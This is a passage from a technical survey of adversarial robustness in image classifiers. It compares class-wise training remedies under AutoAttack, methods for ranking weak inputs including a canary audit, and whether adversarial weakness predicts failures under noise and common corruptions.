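In this formula, η limits how far the class weights can move from equal. With η = 0, all classes count equally, as in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose instead that η = 0.25 and the losses of three classes are 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. The average is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the objective is about 1.62, which is equivalent to weighting the classes 18%, 26% and 56%. With ten classes, putting all the weight on one class would require η = 9, while Zhi and colleagues typically use values below 1. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) presents a related method, FAAL, which uses a different measure of how far the weights may move.

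Jin and colleagues work with the table of errors under attack. Each column is a true class and each row is a predicted class, with the diagonal set to zero because it would hold correct predictions. Each column adds up to that class's error rate, so the largest column sum is the worst-class error. Their method penalizes the table's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the table, used as a matrix, can lengthen a vector. With K classes, the worst-class error is at most √K times this norm.

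The spectral norm is higher when errors are concentrated. If one class has a 60% error rate and the others have no errors, the norm is 0.6 when all the errors go to a single other class and 0.2 when they spread evenly over nine. The penalty is therefore strongest for the kind of confusion that occurs between neighbouring classes.

The table's entries are counts, which change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so during training the method replaces them with a smooth loss that tends to change in the same direction. Jin and colleagues derive the penalty from an upper bound on worst-class error for new data. The bound has another term that grows with the size of the network's parameters, so a small spectral norm alone does not guarantee a small error.

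### Changing the labels

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1. A soft label gives it less and divides the rest among the other classes, which trains the network to be less confident. Zhao and colleagues tested whether hard and easy classes need different labels. They first trained a CIFAR-10 network with a probability of 0.80 on the correct class for every image, then trained it again with 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. Under PGD, robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average hardly changed.

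Their full method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), trains a small network on a larger, robust network's output probabilities. After each pass through the training images, it sharpens the labels of classes with above-average loss and softens the others.

### Results under AutoAttack

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All the networks are versions of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, and all figures are percentages. The figure before each arrow is for a comparable network from the same study, trained without the remedy. That network was trained with TRADES, except for ABSLD, where it was trained with RSLAD. Like ABSLD, RSLAD learns from a larger network, but it treats all classes alike.

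| Remedy | What it adjusts | Study | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | Weights and budgets | Zhao and colleagues | 48.17 → 46.54 | 25.9 → 28.1 | 81.45 → 82.29 |
| BAT | Balance of sources and targets | Zhao and colleagues | 48.17 → 48.18 | 25.9 → 20.7 | 81.45 → 86.72 |
| CFA | Budgets, penalty and parameter averaging | Zhao and colleagues | 48.17 → 50.37 | 25.9 → 26.7 | 81.45 → 78.64 |
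| WAT | Weight on the worst class | Zhao and colleagues | 48.17 → 45.97 | 25.9 → 29.5 | 81.45 → 81.07 |
| DAFA | Weights and budgets, by similarity | Zhao and colleagues | 48.17 → 48.05 | 25.9 → 29.0 | 81.45 → 82.12 |
| ABSLD | Sharpness of the labels | Zhao and colleagues | 51.25 → 50.25 | 25.5 → 31.0 | 82.94 → 83.04 |
| CODAT | Spread of the class losses | Zhi and colleagues | 49.52 → 46.57 | 24.5 → 32.3 | 82.38 → 80.62 |
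| Spectral penalty | Concentrated confusion | Jin and colleagues | 49.05 → 49.73 | 20.7 → 34.9 | 82.54 → 82.86 |

Seven of the eight remedies raised worst-class robust accuracy, but some of the gains are too small to be certain. With 1,000 test images per class, the difference between two scores near 28% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points if their errors are independent, and somewhat less if both networks are tested on the same images. The gains from FRL, CFA, WAT and DAFA in this table are all below 4 points.

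The baselines also differ. Worst-class robust accuracy under TRADES was 25.9% in one study and 20.7% in another, so the spectral penalty's gain of 14 points partly reflects a low starting point. How each study chose which saved version of a network to test may explain some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues considered worst-class robustness when choosing, which favours networks with a strong worst class even when training used no remedy. Lee and colleagues averaged results from the last five passes of three training runs and measured a gain of 9 points for DAFA, compared with 3 here, but they used a different attack.

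Results that recur across studies are more dependable. All three studies in the table tested WAT, with worst-class scores of 29.5%, 30.9% and 30.7% and averages between 46.0% and 46.8%. FAAL has only one comparable result here, a worst-class score of 33.7% in the tests by Jin and colleagues, close to the 34.9% of their own method.

The results give some support to the distance-based explanation. DAFA and FRL both adjust weights and budgets, and they reached similar worst-class scores. But DAFA, which takes weight mainly from similar classes, had 1.5 points higher average robust accuracy. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

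No remedy made the classes equally robust. Even with the spectral penalty, the weakest class was about 15 points below the average. Raising the average does not close the gap either. Jin and colleagues tested a larger network trained with a million extra generated images, which had an average robust accuracy of 61.0% but only 33.8% on its worst class. Their penalty raised accuracy on the worst class to 37.8% and lowered the average to 60.5%.

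On CIFAR-100, the same penalty raised the worst-class score from 1% to 4%, a gain of three test images.

Setting one weight per class also leaves out differences between images in the same class. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measured how far a network relied on the background of each CIFAR-10 image, and found that this reliance varied within classes. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.99% with fixed weights, 53.73% with weights set for each class and 54.56% with weights set for each image.

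### The price in accuracy

WAT raised the worst-class score by 3.6 points but lowered the average by 2.2. If the same class remained the weakest, the other nine classes lost about 2.8 points on average. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors in each class would be.

The remedies' effect on unaltered images ranged from a loss of 2.8 points with CFA to a gain of 5.3 with BAT. But BAT also had the lowest worst-class score in the table.

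These drawbacks add to those of robust training itself. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with conventionally trained models. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
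|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column better estimates how much robust training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have stronger designs or use more training data. It is still approximate. For about half the models, Bunzel had no ordinary result for exactly the same design and used a related one. Counting only exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 figure to −14.0 but leaves only ten models. Some robust models also had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which may make the drop look smaller than it is.

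The most robust CIFAR-10 models lose less accuracy. The top ten under the ℓ∞ budget averaged 93.65% on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

Bunzel's figures are averages over all classes, and the loss of accuracy may vary widely between classes. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 23.5 points for "cat" but only 2.9 for "ship". A developer who cares about a weak class should measure its accuracy separately before deciding whether robust training is worthwhile.

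### Testing the repaired model

Retraining changes the model's gradients and decision boundaries, so a tester has to calculate new perturbations. Reusing the old ones would be a transfer attack, which might miss errors in the new model.

The attack used for testing should also differ from the one used in training. Zhi and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with CFOL, another method that concentrates on the worst class. CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 22.0% to 32.3% under 100 steps of PGD. Under AutoAttack, the gain was only about a third as large, from 18.8% to 22.1%.

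The new test should cover every class, because a remedy that shifts weight from "dog" to "cat" may make "dog" the new weak class. Testing only "cat" would show the improvement but miss any loss on "dog".

Fresh test images are necessary because training can fit the images that guide it. Jin and colleagues found that FRL and FAAL made class strengths and weaknesses on the training images a less reliable guide to those on the test images. Held-out images stop being independent evidence once a method uses them to set weights or budgets.

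Chance can also make a remedy look effective. If a developer repairs a class because it scored lowest, part of that low score may have come from an unlucky training run, so retraining without the remedy might also raise it. Lee and colleagues found that worst-class robust accuracy under TRADES varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. To measure the remedy's effect, the developer can train several networks with it and several without it, then attack them all on the same new images.

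## Finding weak inputs inside a class

A class can have good robust accuracy and still contain inputs that fail under a tiny change. Take these invented ℓ∞ distances to an error for ten images from each of two classes, in steps of 1/255:

| | Distances | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Median distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 | 80% | 10.5/255 | 7/255 |
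| Class 2 | 1, 2, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 | 80% | 10.5/255 | 1/255 |

The two classes have the same robust accuracy and the same median, but one image in class 2 fails when its colour levels change by a single step.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) converts each distance into an attackability score, which is 1 divided by the distance. The average score is 0.10 for class 1 and 0.22 for class 2, and the two weakest images account for two thirds of class 2's total. An input at distance zero has an enormous score, so one such input can dominate the average. The paper therefore also reports the median, the interquartile range and the 95th percentile, which describes the weakest inputs without depending on one extreme value. The paper measures distances in a layer of human-readable concepts inside the model, but the same score works for pixels.

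### Three ways to rank inputs

The most direct way to rank inputs is by distance, measured with a minimum-norm attack, but this may need hundreds or thousands of queries per input. Computing the margin over the runner-up class takes only one forward pass. Adding a backward pass gives Jung and Szyller's first-order estimate of the margin left after an attack, which is the margin minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient.

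The rankings can disagree, as these invented figures show:

| | Margin | ℓ1 norm of gradient | Estimated margin left at 8/255 | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.5 | 5 | 0.34 | 18/255 |
| Image B | 1.0 | 40 | −0.25 | 9/255 |
| Image C | 4.0 | 150 | −0.71 | 5/255 |

A is the hardest input to attack because its margin falls so slowly, even though it has the smallest margin. The first-order estimate correctly ranks C as the weakest. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm would instead rank B as the weakest, at 6.4/255 against 6.8/255 for C. Both formulas assume a constant gradient and consider only the runner-up class, so either can be wrong about a real network.

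On many robust models, the margin alone works well. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) compared margins with distances measured by FAB on 32 adversarially trained CIFAR models. On 30 of them, margin and distance ranked roughly 84% to 93% of image pairs in the same order. On the other two, they agreed on only 64% and 72% of pairs.

A tester who uses margins to catch 95% of the images that fail within 8/255 would also flag 12% to 33% of the robust images on the first 30 models, but about 83% on the other two. One of those two had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, so a robust model can still have uninformative margins. A tester should therefore measure distances on a sample before relying on margins. On an undefended model, the ranking may mean little because almost every input lies close to a boundary.

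An estimate can also predict difficulty better for one attack than for another. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) tested an estimate on a pedestrian detector. They divided the margin by the size of its gradient and corrected for curvature. The estimate's rank correlation with the number of PGD steps needed to make a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output was 0.975 and 0.922 on two datasets. For an attack with a different objective, the correlation was 0.607 and 0.701.

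### Weakness depends on the trained model

Retraining can change which inputs are weak, even with the same data and network design. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. But at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, a verifier could certify an average of 54.3 of the same 100 images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, so much of this variation came from differences in overall robustness. The variation does not show that the images' order from weakest to strongest changed.

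Jung and Szyller scored the CIFAR-10 training images with three networks trained from different seeds. The first-order estimates had correlations of about 0.9 between networks, yet any two networks shared only 125 to 134 of their 500 weakest images. Chance would produce an overlap of about five. A list of weak inputs from one model is thus a useful starting point for another, but most of the entries at the top will differ.

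### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller use this ranking to plant deliberate errors in a model and test how easily an attack can reverse them. They call the planted examples canaries, a term from privacy auditing, where testers add known records to the training data and check whether the model reveals them. The audit works as follows:

1. Train a reference model on the unaltered training data.
2. Among the images it classifies correctly, choose those with the lowest first-order estimates. With 1% canaries, this means 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
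3. Replace each chosen image's label with the reference model's runner-up class. The image stays the same, and no copy with the true label remains.
4. Train a new model on the altered data with the same defence.
5. Keep the canaries to which the new model gives the false label.
6. For each of these, run 20 steps of PGD towards the true label at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and record the smallest budget that restores it.

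The table gives the results, in per cent, for three defences on CIFAR-10. MART is a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified examples. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Defence | Ordinary attack success rate | Canaries given the false label | Recovered, out of those | Recovered, out of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 | 61.4 |
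| MART | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 | 71.4 |
| TRADES | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 | 63.0 |

With standard adversarial training, the new model gave the false label to 337 canaries, and the attack restored the true label for 307 of them. With a budget of 4/255, half the usual one, the attack still restored it for 206.

Jung and Szyller argue that the audit reveals differences between defences that don't show up in ordinary scores. But the 27-point gap in recovery rate between standard adversarial training and TRADES almost disappears when the rate is calculated over all 500 canaries. Much of the gap comes from the difference in how many canaries took the false label.

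The audit also covered two certified defences. Under randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. Under CROWN-IBP, which trains a network to have provable bounds on its outputs, the average ℓ∞ radius was 0.0459 for ordinary images and 0.0090 for canaries. No attack restored a true label within a certified radius, so the audit did not break any certificate.

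### What the recovery rate measures

Unlike an ordinary attack, which turns a correct answer into an error, the recovery attack turns a planted error back into the correct answer. A high success rate therefore shows that the false label is easy to reverse. Likewise, a canary's small certified radius describes the robustness of a wrong answer.

Choosing images near a boundary explains little of the difference between the recovery rates of 36.82% and 91.10%. When Jung and Szyller chose canaries at random and gave them runner-up labels, the recovery rate was still 85.07%. The choice mainly affected the share of canaries to which the model gave the false label, which was 67.40% with the first-order estimate and 13.40% with random selection. Requiring the model to give the false label already favours images near a boundary, regardless of how the auditor first chose them.

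A control experiment also supports this. For each canary, Jung and Szyller found another training image of the same class with a similar first-order estimate and left its label unchanged. The new model gave the runner-up label to 119 of these 500 images, and the attack restored the true label for 118 of the 119, or 99.16%. Mislabelling is therefore not necessary for a high recovery rate, but it makes the errors more common, and the attack then reverses most of them.

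In a separate experiment, repeating the canaries in the training data made the model more likely to learn their false labels and made those errors harder to reverse. When the number of copies of each canary increased from one to ten, the share that took the false label rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, and the recovery rate fell from 65.60% to 35.88%.

The 91.10% therefore describes constructed worst cases, not the failure rate of a deployed model. The auditors picked the images, mislabelled them on purpose, and retrained the model for the audit. The attack success rate on correctly classified near-boundary images that kept their true labels would be a closer measure of weakness in ordinary use. The control experiment does not provide this figure because it attacked only images the model already got wrong.

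The audit also requires control of the training data and procedure, so someone who has only a finished model cannot run it. With white-box access, they can still rank their own labelled images by the first-order estimate and attack the weakest ones directly. On CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, each of the audit's two training runs took about 80 minutes on one GPU, while choosing the canaries took 26 seconds and attacking them took 36 seconds.

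### Weak samples found with random changes

Random changes can also reveal weak inputs, without gradients or retraining. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) made copies of each image by rotating it up to 30 degrees and shifting it up to three pixels. An image's neighbour accuracy is the share of these images, including the original, that the model classifies correctly. They call an image weak if this share is below a chosen threshold, such as 75%. In one example, a network mistook rotated copies of a bird for an airplane, a cat and a dog, but recognised another bird at the same angles. A single score for the class "bird" would not show this difference.

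In *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to training images. They made 50 copies of each image with random noise added. A copy scored zero if the model classified it correctly; otherwise, its score was the model's confidence in the wrong answer. They ranked the images in each class by average score and took the highest-scoring ones as "weak robust" samples. For CIFAR-10, they selected 10,000 images, divided equally among the classes.

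The researchers then altered these weak samples with six attacks and 15 common kinds of image damage, such as blur and fog. With simulated frost, one network misclassified about 45% of the weak samples but less than 30% of the ordinary test images. The weak samples gave higher error rates for every kind of damage except changes in brightness. Higher error rates are expected because the researchers had selected images that fail under noise. The samples make a harder test, but their error rates are not estimates of how often the model fails on ordinary images.

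Nuhu and colleagues used the results to choose which kinds of damage to include in retraining. The network's average error on damaged test images fell from 31.6% to 10.9%, compared with 15.6% for AugMix, an existing training method that mixes altered copies of images. Their method also trained on images perturbed by PGD, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using weak samples to choose the damage.

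This procedure needs the training images and the model's confidence values, while the canary audit also needs control of training. Random noise may miss an image that fails only when perturbed in one direction, so a tester concerned about attackers should also attack the images that pass the noise test.

### Image attackability without the model

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, rank images without using the classifier at all. Their measure, object texture intensity, has three steps:

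1. Mark the pixels that belong to the main object, using a separate network or a person's outline.
2. Measure the texture at each pixel with an edge filter.
3. Add up the texture inside the object and divide by the size of the image.

A low value means the object is small, has little texture, or both. Liang and colleagues argue that such images contain less evidence for the correct class and therefore lie closer to a decision boundary.

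One study ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by texture intensity and attacked eight networks with perturbations calculated on another network. For the lowest-ranked 10% of images, the average attack success rate was 13.39% higher than for images chosen at random. The increase was 6.79% for targeted attacks, and 12.24% for untargeted attacks on adversarially trained models.

The reported attack success rate is a share of all the images, including any that a network misclassified before the attack. Small, blurred objects are harder to recognise even without an attack, so ordinary errors may account for part of the increase in the untargeted tests. The measure can help testers choose which images to attack first, but they have to run the attack to find out whether a particular model is weak on them.

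### When weak inputs share a trait

One advantage of object texture intensity is that people can see what it measures. Liang and colleagues found that attacks on pictures of harps succeeded more often when the harp was small. The weak pictures of sturgeon tended to be low-contrast photographs taken underwater. In such cases, a group defined by object size or contrast may describe the weakness better than the class label.

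Suppose a tester attacks 100 stop signs and 100 yield signs, with these invented results:

| | Errors at dusk | Errors in daylight | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 16 of 20 | 14 of 80 | 30 of 100 |
| Yield | 15 of 20 | 15 of 80 | 30 of 100 |
| Both classes | 31 of 40 (78%) | 29 of 160 (18%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

Both classes have the same error rate, so splitting the results by class does not reveal the weakness. Splitting them by lighting shows that attacks succeed about four times as often at dusk. The developer can then collect more dusk pictures of every kind of sign, instead of giving one class more weight in training.

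To look for a group of weak inputs inside a class, a tester can list the weakest inputs in the class and check whether they share a trait, such as lighting, pose, distance or camera type. The tester must also check whether the trait is more common among the weak inputs than among the robust ones. If 20% of the weak sign images were taken at dusk, and so were 20% of the robust ones, lighting does not explain the weakness.

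A trait picked out from many needs to be tested again on new images, just as a suspected weak class does. The trait is most useful if it predicts weakness in several classes and someone can recognise it without running an attack. If it occurs in only one class, the tester should report the class and trait together, for example "sturgeon underwater". If the weak inputs share no visible trait, ranking them individually is more informative than inventing a group.

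## Whether adversarial weakness predicts ordinary failures

In the invented example at the end of the last section, attacks succeeded more often on signs photographed at dusk. A developer might conclude that the model will also misread more signs at dusk when nobody is attacking it. Developers draw similar conclusions about whole models, and take a poor result under attack as a sign that the model may also do poorly with sensor noise, blur, fog or new surroundings.

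The evidence shows that even if attacks succeed on 90% of images, natural changes of a similar size do not necessarily cause many errors. How easily a model, class or image can be attacked predicts fairly well whether it will be the first to fail under random noise, but poorly whether it will be the first to fail under fog.

### How noise errors and adversarial errors are related

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both kinds of error come from the same decision boundary. They add Gaussian noise, which changes each input number by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the boundary near an image is flat, a noisy copy causes an error only when the noise moves it far enough in one particular direction. The error rate under noise, μ, then determines the ℓ2 distance d to the nearest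 error:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. In an image with 3,072 input numbers, this noise has a typical ℓ2 size of 5.54, about 24 times d. A model that fails on 1% of these noisy copies must therefore also fail under some much smaller change.

The same formula shows how harmless random noise is when it is as large as an attack. The table gives the predicted error rates for two image sizes.

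| Size of the noise, compared with the distance to the boundary | 32 × 32 colour image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | practically never | practically never |
| 20 times | 0.28% | practically never |
| 50 times | 13% | practically never |
| 200 times | 39% | 2.6% |

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most images were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. On average, adversarial training and training on noisy images each increased both the distance and the tolerable noise level. Ranking by distance is therefore a fair guide to the order of failures under Gaussian noise.

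There are exceptions. The model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda picture as "miniature poodle", which put the predicted distance to an error at 0.246. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, a much closer boundary that the poodle errors did not reveal.

### Why noise tests miss adversarial weakness

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple model in which high accuracy, resistance to noise and weakness under attack occur together. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres are a short distance 2d apart. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres.

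In two or three dimensions, the balls would overlap heavily and the classifier would often be wrong. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every input is about d from the boundary, on the correct side. If d = 0.05 and each input has 150,528 numbers, as a 224 by 224 colour image does, the classifier is practically always right. A change of size 0.06 chosen to alter its answer succeeds on more than 99.9% of inputs, while a random change of size 2.5 alters it less than once in a trillion tries.

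The gap between typical inputs and the boundary hides the weakness. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, with no gap. In that case, the chance that random noise causes an error does not shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

The journal version, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), adds a bound for a single image at distance d from a flat boundary. If the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius s around an image with n input numbers, then

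probability of an error ≤ ½ · (1 − d²/s²)^(n/2)

With n = 3,072 and noise ten times as large as the distance, this is about one in ten million.

They tested the idea on real networks. For each image, they found a successful attack, then tried 2,000 random perturbations with ℓ2 sizes up to a fixed multiple of the attack's. For CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the table gives medians over a set of these pairs. The last three rows give the share of attackable images that failed under at least one random perturbation.

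| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images open to attack | 90.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| Failed under noise up to 2 times as large | 0.17% | 0.36% | not tested |
| Failed under noise up to 5 times as large | 2.6% | 5.1% | not tested |
| Failed under noise up to 10 times as large | 40.6% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

One failure in 2,000 tries was enough to count, so the chance that any one random perturbation caused an error was far lower than these percentages.

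Even so, 40.6% is much more than the bound allows for a flat boundary at the measured distance. The attack probably explains much of the difference, because it followed only the gradient at the original image and so would often have overestimated the distance. If the true distances were typically a little over 60% of the measured ones, a flat boundary would produce about the observed rate.

Adding noise during training was also a poor remedy, because it left most images open to attack and large amounts greatly reduced accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moved errors further from the images, but the results are compatible. Sutton and colleagues counted whether any attack of ℓ2 size up to 5 succeeded, and a boundary can move outwards while staying well within that limit.

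### From random noise to the attack direction

Random noise and a tuned attack are two extremes. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures what happens in between:

1. Run an attack on a correctly classified image and record the direction v of its perturbation, as a list of numbers with ℓ2 size 1.
2. Draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 for every input number, and add κ times v.
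3. Scale the result to the same size as the attack's perturbation, in the norm the test uses, and add it to the image.
4. Repeat this 256 times. The share of misclassified copies is the directional perturbation risk.

The concentration parameter κ sets how strongly the noise is biased towards the attack's direction. At κ = 0 the noise is purely random, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. For an image with n input values, the average similarity to the attack's direction is about κ/√(n + κ²), where 1 means the same direction. Rossolini uses the fourth root of n as a reference value for κ. For ImageNet pictures, this gives κ ≈ 20 and a similarity of 0.05.

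The next table shows the results for ResNet-50, an undefended network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. MI-FGSM repeats the FGSM step and carries over part of its earlier steps. The directional noisy attack is Rossolini's own.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for a risk of 25% | Similarity at that κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 | 0.53 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 | 0.37 |
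| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 7.9% | 54 | 0.14 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 | 0.13 |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 | 0.10 |

PGD with 20 steps fooled the network on every image, but perturbations that leaned slightly towards its direction caused errors only 1.5% of the time. FGSM, a cruder attack, failed to fool the network on 7% of images, but perturbations that leaned slightly towards its direction caused errors six times as often as those for PGD.

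A likely reason is that a perturbation at κ ≈ 20 has only a small component along v. Whether it causes an error depends mostly on how fast the margin falls near the original image, and FGSM uses the gradient there. PGD recalculates the gradient at each step, so it can reach a narrow region of errors that nearby directions miss. It then succeeds on more images, but its successes provide less information about the surrounding directions. Attack strength alone does not explain the difference, though, since MI-FGSM was almost as successful as PGD and had five times the risk.

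The directional noisy attack searches for wider regions of errors. At each of ten steps, it makes ten copies of the image with noise biased towards the current perturbation, averages their gradients and moves in that average direction. A direction that helps the attack at only one exact point therefore has little influence. With little noise, the method behaves much like PGD.

Across four ImageNet networks and four budgets, the noisy attack had the highest risk at κ ≈ 20 in 14 of 16 comparisons. It tied with FGSM in one and was slightly behind it in the other. It also succeeded less often as an attack, especially on ViT-B, a network of a different design. At 4/255, it fooled 78.2% of images on ViT-B, compared with 99.7% for PGD.

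The ℓ∞ tests scale Gaussian noise so that its largest entry equals the budget. A typical entry is then only about a fifth of the budget, so the noise is weaker than it sounds, whereas FGSM moves every entry by the full amount. The ranking does not depend on this difference in size. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, where the sizes are directly comparable, the risk on ResNet-50 was 5.3% for PGD, 11.7% for FGSM and 12.8% for the noisy attack.

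Rossolini overstates the risk at κ ≈ 20 by describing it as statistically plausible under random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in any fixed direction, so in practice it would never produce a shift of 20. The 10.6% is therefore better read as a measure of how wide the region of errors around an attack is, not as an estimate of how often noise will make ResNet-50 fail. To estimate failure rates under noise, a tester has to use κ = 0. Rossolini also did this, with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image, and still found far fewer errors than the attacks did, except at large budgets.

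Low confidence may also help identify images vulnerable to noise, and it takes less computation to check. In the study, the high-risk images at κ = 5 were mostly those on which the network already had low confidence. High-confidence images became high-risk in large numbers only at κ = 50 or more. Confidence is a poor guide, however, to which images resist an attack on an undefended network.

### Tests with common corruptions

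Fog and blur, unlike random noise, change neighbouring pixels together. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test for such changes, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The damage does not depend on the model, so the score is an average over fixed conditions, with no search for the worst case.

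Studies disagree about whether robustness to attacks also helps against common corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to corruptions, especially to fog and contrast changes. Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved robustness on CIFAR-10-C.

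The training budget explains part of the conflict. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies took existing robust models without adjusting ε. They tried several budgets themselves and obtained these accuracies with the best ones:

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
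|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The gain was about 8 or 9 points on CIFAR-10 but less than 1 point on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet whose photographs are larger than CIFAR-10's.

The best ℓ∞ training budget for accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was only 1/255. Training with the usual 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy on these images, slightly below that of the ordinary network. A larger budget lowers accuracy on unaltered images more, and Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. A developer who chose between these networks by their robust accuracy at 8/255 would very probably have picked the one that is less accurate on corrupted images.

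Every training method in the comparison lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, two of the 15 corruptions, even though ℓ2 adversarial training improved the average for each of the four corruption groups. Adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each training batch gave 85.0% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, higher than either kind of adversarial training. That method had some advantage, since Gaussian noise is one of the test's corruptions.

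A defence can fail against attackers and still help with everyday image damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this with Adversarial Logit Pairing, an ImageNet defence that failed against both targeted and untargeted attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that a learned feature that a tiny adversarial change can destroy need not be fragile under blur, compression or other common damage.

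New surroundings can also change which backgrounds appear with which objects. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies models trained on data where a misleading cue accompanies the right answer 95% of the time, then tested on data where that pattern doesn't hold. Adversarial perturbations can raise or lower accuracy under this shift, depending on how strong the misleading cue is and how easy the features are to separate. Robust accuracy on the original data is therefore not enough to predict how a model will do in a new place.

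### Whether the same classes are weak

There is less evidence about classes. Medi and colleagues tested five of their six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. "Bird", "deer" and "dog", which had below-average accuracy on unaltered images, remained the weakest classes. The networks' most common wrong answer was "cat", as it was under attack.

However, an ordinary accuracy test would have picked out the same three classes, so the agreement does not show that attacks add anything to the prediction. The match also depends on the study. "Deer", the weakest class in Medi and colleagues' own attacks, is one of the three, but "cat", which Benz and colleagues found much more vulnerable than the other CIFAR-10 classes, is not. The two studies used different networks, so a developer who wants to know whether attacks pick out the right classes has to run both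 tests on the same model.

A weak class found by attack is a sensible place to start a corruption test, which should still cover the other classes.

### Whether robust models err as people do

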